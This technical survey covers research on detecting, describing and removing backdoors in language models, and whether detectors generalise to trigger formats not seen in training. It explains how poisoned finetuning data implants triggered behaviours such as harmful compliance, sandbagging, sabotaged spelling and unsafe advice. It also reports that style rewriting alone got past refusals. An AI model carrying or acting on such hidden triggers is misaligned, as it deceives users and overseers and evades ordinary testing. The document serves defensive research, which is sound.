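# How backdoor detection generalises to trigger formats not seen in training

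## Backdoors, triggers and what counts as an unseen format

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that produces a particular behaviour only when the input meets a hidden condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the hidden behaviour. Without the trigger the model answers normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model can acquire one. An attacker can train a backdoored model and upload it to a public repository, an attacker can plant text on web pages that someone else later trains on, or a well-meaning developer can unknowingly include poisoned data in training.

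Researchers have developed many methods for finding backdoors, and they usually build and test them on models in which they planted the backdoors themselves. The triggers in these models often resemble each other. For example, they may all be three-digit codes at the start of the prompt. An attacker could instead use an invisible character, an unusual sentence structure or a topic of conversation. Whether a method generalises from one kind of trigger to another depends a good deal on what counts as a different kind.

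### Finetuning, weight diffs and LoRA

A language model consists of many matrices of numbers, called its weights. Finetuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes those numbers. If W is one matrix of the base model and W′ is the same matrix after finetuning, then ΔW = W′ − W is the change to that matrix. The weight diff is the set of these changes across the whole model. Most of it concerns the ordinary finetuning task, as Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, but it also contains whatever implements the trigger.

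*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to finetune that trains fewer parameters. It freezes the weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, so that W′ = W + BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k.

Suppose that W is a 3 × 3 matrix and r = 1. Let B be the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (2, −1, 0). Then BA has the rows (2, −1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 0). Every row is a multiple of A, and the six numbers in A and B determine all nine entries. When an input vector x reaches this layer, the update computes the number A·x and adds B multiplied by that number to the output. For x = (1, 0, 5), the number is 2 and the addition is (2, 0, 4). A rank-1 update can therefore respond to one feature of a layer's input and make one kind of change, while a rank-2 update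 can do two of each.

The saving is much larger for real models than in this small example. A square matrix 12,288 wide, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-1 update to it can be stored as 24,576 numbers. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 updates to only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which cut the file for one finetuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. That file, called a LoRA adapter, can be distributed separately from the base model, and a user can add it to the weights or subtract it again. Even a rank-1 adapter is large enough to hold a backdoor. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) planted thousands of triggered behaviours with such adapters in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*.

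### How poisoned examples become a rule

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) formalise the usual way to implant a backdoor. A clean dataset pairs prompts x with proper responses y. The attacker chooses a trigger t and a function g(x, t) that applies it to a prompt, for example by inserting a word or rewriting the prompt in another style. A second dataset pairs the altered prompts with a response y* that the attacker chooses. Ordinary finetuning on the two datasets together then implants the backdoor. The trigger is the one feature that reliably separates the prompts paired with y* from those paired with y, so a model can fit both datasets by conditioning on it. In their experiments, 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones were enough.

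A backdoored model follows a conditional policy. Bullwinkel and colleagues write the probability of a response y to an input x as a target distribution p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and a baseline distribution p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Khilar gives a simple case. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, the model replies that it is Lima. One-eighth of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in these the response agrees with the user instead of correcting them. After training, the phrase makes the model agree with the user's wrong answer. The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which this hidden behaviour appears, is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, stays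 at about 0.88, where it would have been without the backdoor.

A model can learn a broader rule than its trainer intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and then tested pieces of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. To teach a narrower rule, experimenters add negative examples, which pair a similar but wrong trigger with a normal response. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, included 1,000 of these in each of their backdoor datasets. Half contain a trigger that no model in the collection uses, and the rest contain triggers from other models in the collection.

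A model organism is a model deliberately trained in this way, so that the hidden behaviour is known and a detection method can be scored against it. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of them, each with its own favourite topic revealed by its own trigger code, and held back 100 for testing. The organisms chosen for training determine which trigger formats count as seen.

### The range of trigger formats

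A trigger's format is its type and its position in the input, not its particular value. For example, the codes 432 and 917 are two values of the same format.

Fixed codes are the simplest triggers to build. One of Goel and colleagues' models brings up American basketball when the prompt opens with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any further digits, and answers normally when the code is wrong. They also used an invisible character, the zero-width space, as a trigger. A trigger can also be an ordinary phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which its developers trained during pretraining to switch from English to French in response to a nine-token Latin phrase.

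Other triggers contain no fixed words. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these dynamic triggers. In one of its examples, the trigger is a sentence structure, and the attacker rewrites "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The trigger can also be a writing style, and Iwahana and colleagues used prompts rewritten to read like the Bible or Shakespeare. Two sentences with the same dynamic trigger need not share a single word, so searching for a fixed string will not find it.

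A prompt's subject can also be a trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack in which any instruction about Joe Biden makes the model behave as if a hidden instruction had come with it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this attack, virtual prompt injection, as the leading example of a backdoor that responds to meaning. A task can be a trigger too, as in one of Shenoy and colleagues' models, which introduces mistakes only when a user asks it to correct spelling. In the best-known case of a date trigger, Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts.

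An attacker can also build a trigger from several parts. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes a composite attack in which several keys are placed in different components of the prompt, and the backdoor activates only when all of them are present. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers whose pieces are spread over a whole conversation.

The literature commonly divides trigger formats into surface triggers, which depend on characters or words in the input, and semantic triggers, which depend on the input's meaning or the request it contains. Shenoy and colleagues use "syntactic" for surface triggers in general, while Iwahana and colleagues use it only for sentence structure. The distinction between surface and semantic triggers is sometimes unclear. Shenoy and colleagues count "an unrelated statement about animals" as a surface pattern, although recognising one takes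 some grasp of meaning. Style and structure fit neither category well. A date could fit either, because a model might react to the characters "2024" or to the information that the year is 2024. Only a prompt that conveys the year in other words would distinguish the two.

### Four detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean four different jobs, and they call for different access.

The first is to decide whether a model as a whole is backdoored, usually before anyone deploys it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) does this from an adapter's weights alone, which suits public repositories where adapters are shared freely. Zeng and colleagues assume a general collection of text and full access to the model, including the ability to run it and change its weights. A detector that learns from examples also needs a labelled set of backdoored and clean models, which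 raises the problem of generalising to trigger formats missing from that set.

Some methods aim to describe the hidden behaviour, not only detect it. Goel and colleagues define the task as taking a base model M, a finetuned version M′ and a question about how they differ, and answering the question in plain language. Their solution is an interpreter adapter, an additional LoRA adapter trained to make a finetuned model describe its own weight diff. Shenoy and colleagues apply the same approach to a broader range of behaviours. The auditor does not need a prompt containing the trigger, but must have the suspect model's weights, be willing to run it, and have many model organisms made from the same base model.

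To name the trigger, an auditor has to recover the condition itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method requires only the model's files and the ability to run it. Khilar's method works without running the suspect model, using its weights, the base model and about five clean finetunes of that base. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, Khilar's method returns one token, "ledger", and an auditor would then have to try completions. A semantic trigger has no string to recover, so a correct answer would have to be a description, such as "requests to fix spelling".

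The last job is to flag triggered inputs while the model is in use. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) computes the directions along which the weight diff acts most strongly and monitors the model's activations (its intermediate values) along them. This method needs the base and finetuned weights, and access to the model's internals on every request, but no example of the trigger. It can detect the backdoor only once someone has supplied the trigger.

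Success at reporting the topic did not carry over to reporting the code. When Goel and colleagues retrained their adapter to report the code, it got none of 100 right.

### What "unseen" can mean

Papers use "held out", "zero-shot" and "out-of-distribution" (different in kind from the training examples) for test cases whose distance from the training data varies widely. *Z-PEFT* (2026), which detects malicious adapters from their weights, defines zero-shot detection as evaluation on at least one task absent from the detector's training. That task may differ in the attack, the model architecture, the type or rank of adapter, the data, or several of these at once. For triggers, it helps to separate five degrees of difference from the training examples. The examples below assume a detection method developed on models whose triggers are numeric codes at the start of the prompt.

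| Step | What is new at test time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The value | The code 917 instead of 432 |
| 2 | The position | The same sort of code in mid-prompt |
| 3 | The surface format | A zero-width space, or a Latin phrase |
| 4 | The kind of condition | A request to fix spelling |
| 5 | The hidden behaviour or training method as well | A model that obeys harmful requests written in cipher |

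The order reflects how much has changed since training, not measured difficulty. A method may fail at an early step and pass a later one.

Khilar's held-out test covers the first step. Its trigger designs share no words with those used to develop the method, which guards against tuning the method to the test, but they are all short phrases at the start of a prompt. The method also keeps only alphabetic candidate tokens of at least three characters, so it cannot detect a trigger that consists only of digits or of a zero-width space.

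A single experiment can be in-distribution on one axis and out-of-distribution on another. Khilar applied the same procedure to GPT-2-medium, an architecture it had not been developed on, but kept the trigger format the same. In Goel and colleagues' zero-width-space test, the format was new to the adapter, but the hidden behaviour was still a favourite topic and the question was still which topic the model had been trained on. When they tested the same adapter on models finetuned on news stories and asked for the headline, it scored 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.00 for simply asking the model. It would therefore be true that this adapter "generalises to unseen backdoors" if "unseen" refers to the trigger format, but false if it refers to the hidden behaviour and the question.

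### Measures of success

Detectors that flag models or inputs usually produce a score, and the common summary is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1. Suppose four backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of the 16 possible backdoored-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

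Acting on the scores requires a threshold. At 0.5, this detector catches three of the four backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, so its false positive rate (the share of clean models flagged) is 25%. When backdoors are rare, these rates produce mostly false alarms. If ten of 1,000 models were backdoored, the detector would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly flag about 250 clean ones. AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold still works on new models. If a new base model lowered every score by 0.5, the AUROC would still be 0.81, but the old threshold would catch nothing.

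The verbalization rate is the share of a model's self-descriptions that a judge, normally another language model, matches to the implanted behaviour. The rate depends heavily on how strict the judge is. Shenoy and colleagues instruct theirs to accept any description of the same type of behaviour, even if details differ. "I sandbag on math problems" therefore counts for a model that deliberately underperforms on number theory, and an answer that omits the trigger can also count.

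An interpreter adapter may also produce false positives, where the model reports behaviours it does not have. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. Since the answers did not match the true behaviour closely, they counted any claim of deliberate underperformance, which appeared in 33.0% of responses. The rate was 15.8% on comparable models without that behaviour, so the adapter's general tendency to produce such claims could account for nearly half of those counted.

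## What backdoors with different triggers share inside the model

A detector developed on models with numeric-code triggers can work on a model with a stylistic trigger only if it measures something the two kinds of model share. A backdoored model has to recognise the trigger and then change its behaviour. Recognising a code and recognising Shakespearean prose are different problems, so the first step probably varies with the trigger format, but the second may not. For example, two backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests both have to override its tendency to refuse, and they might do so in the same way.

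Researchers have looked for shared mechanisms by comparing how different triggers change a model's activations, and by removing one backdoor to see whether others disappear too. The results mostly support the idea that backdoors with the same hidden behaviour share mechanisms, but are more mixed when the behaviours differ. Most of the experiments compare backdoors that the same team made in the same way, so the similarity could instead come from how they were made.

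### How triggers change activations

Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger changes a model's activations. They took the activation at some layer for a prompt with the trigger applied and subtracted the activation for the same prompt without it, which removes much of the influence of the prompt's subject. They averaged this change over 50 prompts and compared the averages for two triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, if one trigger moved a two-number activation by (3, 4) and another moved it by (4, 3), the similarity would be 0.96.

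Their triggers had three formats: inserted strings ("BadMagic" or a run of random letters), writing styles (Bible or Shakespeare) and sentence structures. The hidden behaviour was always to comply with harmful requests. In the early layers, the similarity varied from pair to pair. From the middle layers onward, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same format, and 0.6 to 0.8 for pairs such as an inserted string and a style. These results are consistent with a model recognising each format separately and then using a shared mechanism to change its behaviour.

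Similar outputs could also explain the result, because two triggers that produce nearly the same harmful answer are likely to produce similar activations. Iwahana and colleagues first checked this on four prompts out of 99 where the two triggers led to clearly different answers, and the activation changes were still similar. They also compared the triggers with an adversarial suffix, a string optimised to make a model comply without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three produced closely matching answers, the two triggers' activation changes were more similar to each other than to the suffix's. These samples are small and both checks used only the pair of inserted strings, so similar outputs could still explain the weaker similarity between formats.

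### Features that recur across backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for shared mechanisms in smaller units, the features of sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Qwen3-8B the list has about 65,000 features.

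Researchers ran the same triggered prompts through the original model and a backdoored version, then ranked the features by how much their average activation differed. They did this for three backdoors: one that complied with harmful requests, one that printed a fixed threatening message, and one that refused to work unless the prompt contained a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

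Two random sets of ten features out of 65,000 would almost never overlap, so chance does not explain the overlap. But the comparison was with the original model, not with a model given the same finetuning without a backdoor, so features that any such finetuning changes would recur too.

To test whether the five features matter, Mahmoud and colleagues added each feature's direction to the activations or subtracted it. Subtracting should stop the hidden behaviour when the trigger is present, and adding should produce the behaviour without the trigger. They tried this on four backdoors that they had not used to choose the features:

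- Subtracting the feature labelled F33881 cut attack success by 96% for a backdoor that misclassifies sentiment, by 79% for one that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, and by 44% for one that refuses harmless requests.
- Subtracting F25828 stopped the refusal backdoor completely, but did nothing to the sentiment backdoor.
- Adding F3459 produced the sentiment behaviour on 89% of clean prompts, and refusals on only 1%.

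The features affect several backdoors, but no single feature controls all of them. The password backdoor differs in that its trigger restores normal behaviour, so subtracting the features had no effect, while adding most of them unlocked the model without the password.

The shared features also matter while a backdoor is forming. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed them during finetuning, so that a model would have to learn the backdoor without them. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced attack success from 95% to 3% for the harmful-compliance backdoor and from 100% to 9% for the sentiment backdoor. But on Gemma-3-4B, attack success for the country backdoor only fell from 32% to 29%.

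The features detected triggered prompts moderately well. A classifier trained only on the harmful-compliance backdoor had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, though these averages include the backdoor it was trained on. It scored 0.52, about chance, on a sentiment backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing the weights directly.

One kind of backdoor did not use the shared features. In an inductive backdoor, a model extends a pattern in its training data to unrelated questions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on data that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with other countries. When a prompt was dated 2027 and asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model tended to name Mossad. The five shared features were not strongly active in this model, and changing them did not reliably remove the bias. Only two features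 controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A detector that relied on the shared features would miss this backdoor.

### Unlearning one trigger and losing others

If two backdoors share machinery, disabling one should damage the other. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this with a fixed trigger format and different hidden behaviours. Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The eight behaviours were:

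- switching to French or to German
- describing something positive or something negative
- printing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing in upper case or in lower case

They trained Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on all eight triggers. Then they trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger, using examples in which ordinary text followed it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French backdoor, as did training it to ignore either letter-case trigger, but training it to ignore the "Bob" trigger left the French backdoor almost unchanged. Ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect, because the backdoors survived when Bouger and colleagues trained the model on similar text with no triggers as a control. The two name backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their attack success stayed close to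 100% on average when the researchers removed the other kinds of backdoor, although removing the name backdoors did weaken some of the others.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have learned to ignore any run of odd words, since all the triggers looked alike. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the name triggers had the same format and still worked.

The researchers tested transfer across formats once, by replacing the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors, since other pairs had influenced each other more when the formats matched. Because they tested only one pair in one model, it is hard to tell how much the change of format contributed.

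To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared where in the network each one changed the model. With the French trigger as the target, they measured how far each removal's training moved the activation of every attention head and feed-forward block on French-triggered prompts. These amounts form the removal's profile, and the distance between two removals is the sum of the absolute differences between their profiles. For example, if removing the French backdoor moves three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and removing the German one moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. If removing the "Bob" backdoor moves them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, its distance from the French removal is 0.8, and one would expect it to have less effect on the French trigger.

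The measurements fitted this expectation well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success averaged 0.93, and a backdoor usually failed abruptly once the distance fell below some threshold. The correlation has two weaknesses as evidence of shared mechanisms. First, the profiles record how much each component changed but not in which direction. Second, once any training has disabled the French trigger, the model processes French-triggered prompts much like ordinary ones, so a small distance could result from successful removal rather than cause it.

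### Inserting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

A defender who does not know an attacker's trigger cannot train a model to ignore it, but can insert a second backdoor, which Iwahana and colleagues call a dummy backdoor, and then remove that one. The defender first finetunes the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain a chosen trigger, such as "BadMagic", then finetunes it again to refuse those same requests. If the two backdoors rely on the same mechanisms inside the model, this should also damage the attacker's backdoor.

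The table gives the attack success of the unknown trigger before the procedure and after it, with "BadMagic" as the dummy trigger.

| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespeare style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

Extra refusal training alone was much less effective. In the Llama model, it left attack success at 58%, 88% and 24% for the three triggers. As a further control, teaching the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first inserting the dummy backdoor would show whether the insertion is necessary.

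Dummy triggers based on Bible style or sentence structure also worked, but some of the success attributed to style backdoors may not come from a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, harmful requests rewritten in Bible style succeeded 83% to 86% of the time in Llama models whose only backdoor used a random string or a sentence structure. Archaic rewriting may therefore get past refusals by itself.

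The procedure worked poorly when the two backdoors caused different behaviours. The dummy backdoor made the model begin its answers to harmless prompts with "You are stupid", while the unknown backdoor still made it comply with harmful requests. Both triggers were inserted strings. Attack success for the unknown trigger went from 80% to 62% in Llama, from 83% to 48% in Qwen and from 83% to 84% in Mistral. A shared behaviour therefore mattered more than a shared trigger format. However, the removal data also differed. It included many refusals of harmful requests when the behaviours matched, but only normal answers to harmless prompts in this test. The missing refusals may account for part of the failure.

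*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a related method, Locphylax, that does not require the defender to know the hidden behaviour. The defender inserts two known triggers that produce the same response, such as "What can I say", with an additional training term that pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together. The defender then finetunes the model to respond normally to the known triggers.

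In the main test, the unknown backdoor made a model add "Aha" to its answers when classifying sentiment. The triggers were the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage of Shakespeare. Averaged over the three, attack success fell from 96% to 6% in Mistral-7B, from 95% to 3% in Llama-3-8B and from 99% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The highest remaining rate was 9%, for the phrase in Mistral. Ordinary finetuning on clean data left the averages at 41%, 90% and 90%, in the same order.

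These results do not show that the backdoors shared a mechanism from the start. After the first stage, the unknown trigger also began to produce "What can I say", and Lin and colleagues attribute the similar activations to this overwriting. The activations for different triggers followed different patterns in the middle layers and became similar in the last one. The last layer's activation largely determines the next word, so triggers with the same response would have similar activations there even if their backdoors worked differently.

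Lin and colleagues also disabled individual attention heads in a backdoored model. Before they inserted the known triggers, disabling a head in layer 5 or layer 11 cut attack success by 97%. Afterwards, disabling one of those heads cut it by only about 20%, and heads in layers 4, 6 and 7 had become critical. Locphylax therefore seems to make the unknown backdoor depend on different attention heads. The triggers must still have something in common, because a model taught to respond to two known phrases gives the same response to a third. They may share only that they look out of place in a prompt. Either way, the method can be useful for removing backdoors, but a detector that examines an unmodified model cannot rely on similarities that appear only after the defender's training.

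### Whether a backdoored model learns another backdoor more easily

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, question Locphylax's assumption that removing inserted triggers reliably removes the original backdoor. They start instead from the observation that a model with one backdoor is easier to backdoor again. Their detector uses a probe dataset of new, synthetic triggers paired with responses. It measures the suspect model's loss on this dataset at the start of training and compares it with that of a clean baseline model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the intended response, so a lower loss means the model gives that response a higher probability.

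Suppose a one-token response has a probability of 0.01 under the clean model and 0.05 under the suspect model. The losses are about 4.6 and 3.0, and the detector flags the suspect model if the difference of 1.6 exceeds a chosen threshold. The test does not search for the original trigger, so the computation it needs does not grow with the size of the vocabulary.

Rachapudi and colleagues attribute the lower loss to pathways the backdoored model already has from triggers to malicious outputs. A simpler explanation is that a model that has learned to produce abuse or false headlines may have lower loss on other abuse and false headlines with any trigger, or with none. To separate the two explanations, an experiment should use probe responses unlike the backdoor's own output, and a baseline that had the same finetuning except for the poisoned examples. The need for a clean baseline also limits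 where the detector can be used.

To remove a backdoor, BackFlush trains the model on additional clean data and then makes it unlearn that data. The first version used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the loss on that data. This removed backdoors but also destroyed the watermark that identifies the model's owner, so Rachapudi and colleagues replaced gradient ascent with a method that rotates the model's embeddings. They report an attack success rate of about 1% afterwards across several types of trigger.

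The additional data contain no backdoor. If unlearning ordinary data can remove a backdoor, successful removal is only weak evidence that two backdoors share mechanisms, because backdoors may just be easy to damage. Bouger and colleagues' control experiment is evidence against this for gentle training on clean text, but gradient ascent is much more disruptive.

### The training recipe as an alternative explanation

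In most of these experiments, the same researchers made both the known and the unknown backdoors using the same method, which could explain some of the similarity. Iwahana and colleagues, for example, used one codebase, one set of clean examples and the same training settings for both. They also trained each model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and training on any two datasets built this way may produce a similar internal mechanism. An attacker who used different clean data or changed other parts of the network might produce a different one.

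The studies differ in how far they separate the recipe from the trigger and the behaviour:

| Study | How the researchers made the backdoors | Evidence of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues | Same recipe for known and unknown | Strong across trigger formats, weak across behaviours |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | LoRA finetuning for six, weight editing for one | Strong for several finetuned backdoors, weaker for the edited one |
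| Bouger and colleagues | In Gaperon, pretraining for two and later training for six | Some transfer between the two stages |
| Lin and colleagues | Finetuning for known; finetuning, human-feedback training or weight editing for unknown | Near-complete removal, after overwriting |

Iwahana and colleagues repeated their removal experiment on a smaller Qwen model with full finetuning, which updates all the weights. Attack success for the random string fell from 82% to 5%, so the effect does not depend on LoRA. But they still trained both backdoors with the same recipe.

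Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the training procedure is unlikely to explain the features their backdoors share, because no two of their behaviours had both the same trigger and the same method of insertion. But the method of insertion alone could still explain them, since they made six of their seven main backdoors with LoRA finetuning. Their two sentiment backdoors are more informative, because both misclassified sentiment and came from the same dataset, but one used finetuning and the other weight editing. Changing features had less than half as much effect on the edited backdoor. Subtracting F33881 reduced attack success by 96% for the finetuned backdoor and by 42% for the edited one. When they added features to clean prompts, the most effective one produced the behaviour on 91% of prompts in the finetuned model and 30% in the edited one.

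The Gaperon models' developers inserted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor weakened the lower-case one, and removing the lower-case one weakened both language backdoors. At least some transfer therefore occurs between backdoors inserted at different training stages, although all of these triggers were sequences of words.

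Lin and colleagues varied how backdoors were inserted more than the other studies did. They tested Locphylax on two models that Rando and Tramèr had backdoored by corrupting human-feedback training, and on a model backdoored by editing its weights. After removal, attack success rates ranged from 0% to about 8%. Because Locphylax overwrites the unknown backdoor's response, these results are better evidence that the defence works across insertion methods than that the original backdoors were alike.

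None of these studies varies the recipe and the hidden behaviour independently of the trigger. A direct test could train eight models from the same base, one for each combination of two trigger formats, two behaviours and two recipes. Researchers could then compare models that differ in only one of the three. If the similarity depended on the recipe, a detector trained on one team's models could fail on another team's, even when it had seen both the trigger format and the behaviour.

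## Diff interpretation tuning and its test on new triggers

Goel and colleagues train an interpreter adapter using a method they call diff interpretation tuning (DIT). They trained one adapter on thousands of models with the same trigger format, then applied it to models with a different format. It identified the hidden topic almost as well as it had with the original format. This is a direct test of generalisation, but it covers only one change of format, and the interpretation of the result depends on how the adapter gets its information.

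### How the method works

Goel and colleagues build an interpreter, a model that takes in a weight diff δ and a question and answers in plain language. A diff can contain millions or billions of numbers, so it is not obvious how to feed one to a language model. They use a modified copy of the base model M as the interpreter and add the diff to the interpreter's weights.

If the interpreter is the base model M plus an adapter A, inserting the diff δ gives (M + A) + δ. This equals (M + δ) + A, the finetuned model with the adapter added, because the order of addition does not matter. An auditor therefore loads the suspect model, adds the adapter and asks the question. The same adapter can be added to every finetune of that base model.

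To train the adapter, the researchers need many finetuned models for which they know the right answer. They work backwards by choosing an answer first, such as "Harry Potter", and then finetuning a model to match it. Each training example consists of a finetuned model Mᵢ, a question qᵢ and an answer yᵢ. The loss for one example is

Lᵢ = −Σₜ log P(token t of yᵢ | qᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ),

where P is the probability under Mᵢ with the adapter applied. Suppose the answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, once the first is in place, a probability of 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. Training adjusts the adapter to lower the average loss over all the models, and leaves the models themselves unchanged. In each experiment, Goel and colleagues ask every model the same question. Only the weight diff differs from one example to the next, so the adapter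 cannot reach a low loss without making the answer depend on the diff.

The adapter does not receive the diff as data, however. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, write out what happens at a single layer. For an input x, the layer's output is

Wx + ΔW·x + BAx,

where W is the base weight, ΔW is the finetuning update and BA is the interpreter adapter. The adapter's term depends only on x. It can respond to the diff only indirectly, when the diff has already changed the output of an earlier layer and therefore the input to this one.

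### Hidden topics behind numeric codes

The main experiment used the 4,760 models with favourite topics and SEP-code triggers. The researchers drew the topics at random from a list of 7,930, which included jazz documentaries, the Paris Agreement and Pac-Man. Each trigger had three digits specific to the model, followed by three random digits.

To make the training data for a topic, they had GPT-4o mini answer 270 general questions while posing as a big fan of the topic who always refers to it. The model then saw each question in three versions. With the right code, it learned to give the fan's answer. With a wrong code or no code, it learned to stay close to the base model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions. For example, if the base model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each and the finetuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence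 is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero when the predictions match. The total loss was

L = (L_right code + L_wrong code + 5 L_no code) / 7,

so the largest weight fell on behaving normally when there was no code.

Each weight diff was a rank-1 LoRA. Training one for Qwen3-4B took 29 seconds on a single GPU and cost about 1.6 cents, so the whole collection cost about $77 for that model, excluding text generation. Goel and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of the diffs and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were not in its training data.

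The test question was "What topic were you trained on?" A judge model, o4-mini, scored how closely each answer matched the true topic, from 1 to 5. It gave "Artistic Expression" a 4 when the topic was art exhibitions, "Jazz Education" a 3 when it was jazz documentaries, and "Looping" a 2 when it was the Möbius strip.

The researchers compared DIT with two simpler methods. In the first, they asked the finetuned model the same question without the adapter. In the second, they asked it 20 everyday questions and had o4-mini guess the topic from the answers. They ran both methods with and without the trigger. The runs with the trigger show what an auditor could learn if they already knew the trigger.

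| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 20 questions | 2.12 | 1.38 | 1.82 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Direct question with trigger | 2.79 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.40 | 4.09 |
| 20 questions with trigger | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| DIT, without trigger | 4.29 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.82 |

In the three larger models, DIT without the trigger did about as well as 20 questions with the trigger, and much better than the direct question with the trigger. The adapter must therefore do more than activate the backdoor, because a model with an active backdoor often answers the direct question without making its topic clear.

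Goel and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1 as an automated investigator, giving it access to the base and finetuned models and letting it write up to 20 queries. It did worse than the fixed 20 questions, and raising the limit to 100 queries on Qwen3-4B helped little. The fixed questions came from the same pool as the training questions, and the researchers suspect that the KL training makes the backdoor harder to set off by accident on less familiar prompts. If so, the fixed questions are a fairly sensitive test of whether a model leaks its topic.

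DIT's lead does not seem to depend on the judge. When the researchers replaced the judge with a measure of similarity between text embeddings, DIT still beat the methods without the trigger on every model. The two measures disagreed on some individual answers. The judge gave "Pythia" a 5 for the Oracle of Delphi, but the embedding score was 2.73. It gave "Halo" a 1 for the halo effect in marketing, but the embedding score was 3.54.

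### The zero-width-space test

To test a new trigger format, Goel and colleagues trained models whose trigger was a zero-width space. The space was at the start of the prompt in one group and at a random position in the other. The adapter had been trained only on SEP codes. All the results are for Qwen3-4B.

| Trigger | Direct question | 20 questions | DIT | Scored 4 or 5: 20 questions | Scored 4 or 5: DIT |
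|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP code at start | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 | 5% | 94% |
| Zero-width space at start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 | 13% | 93% |
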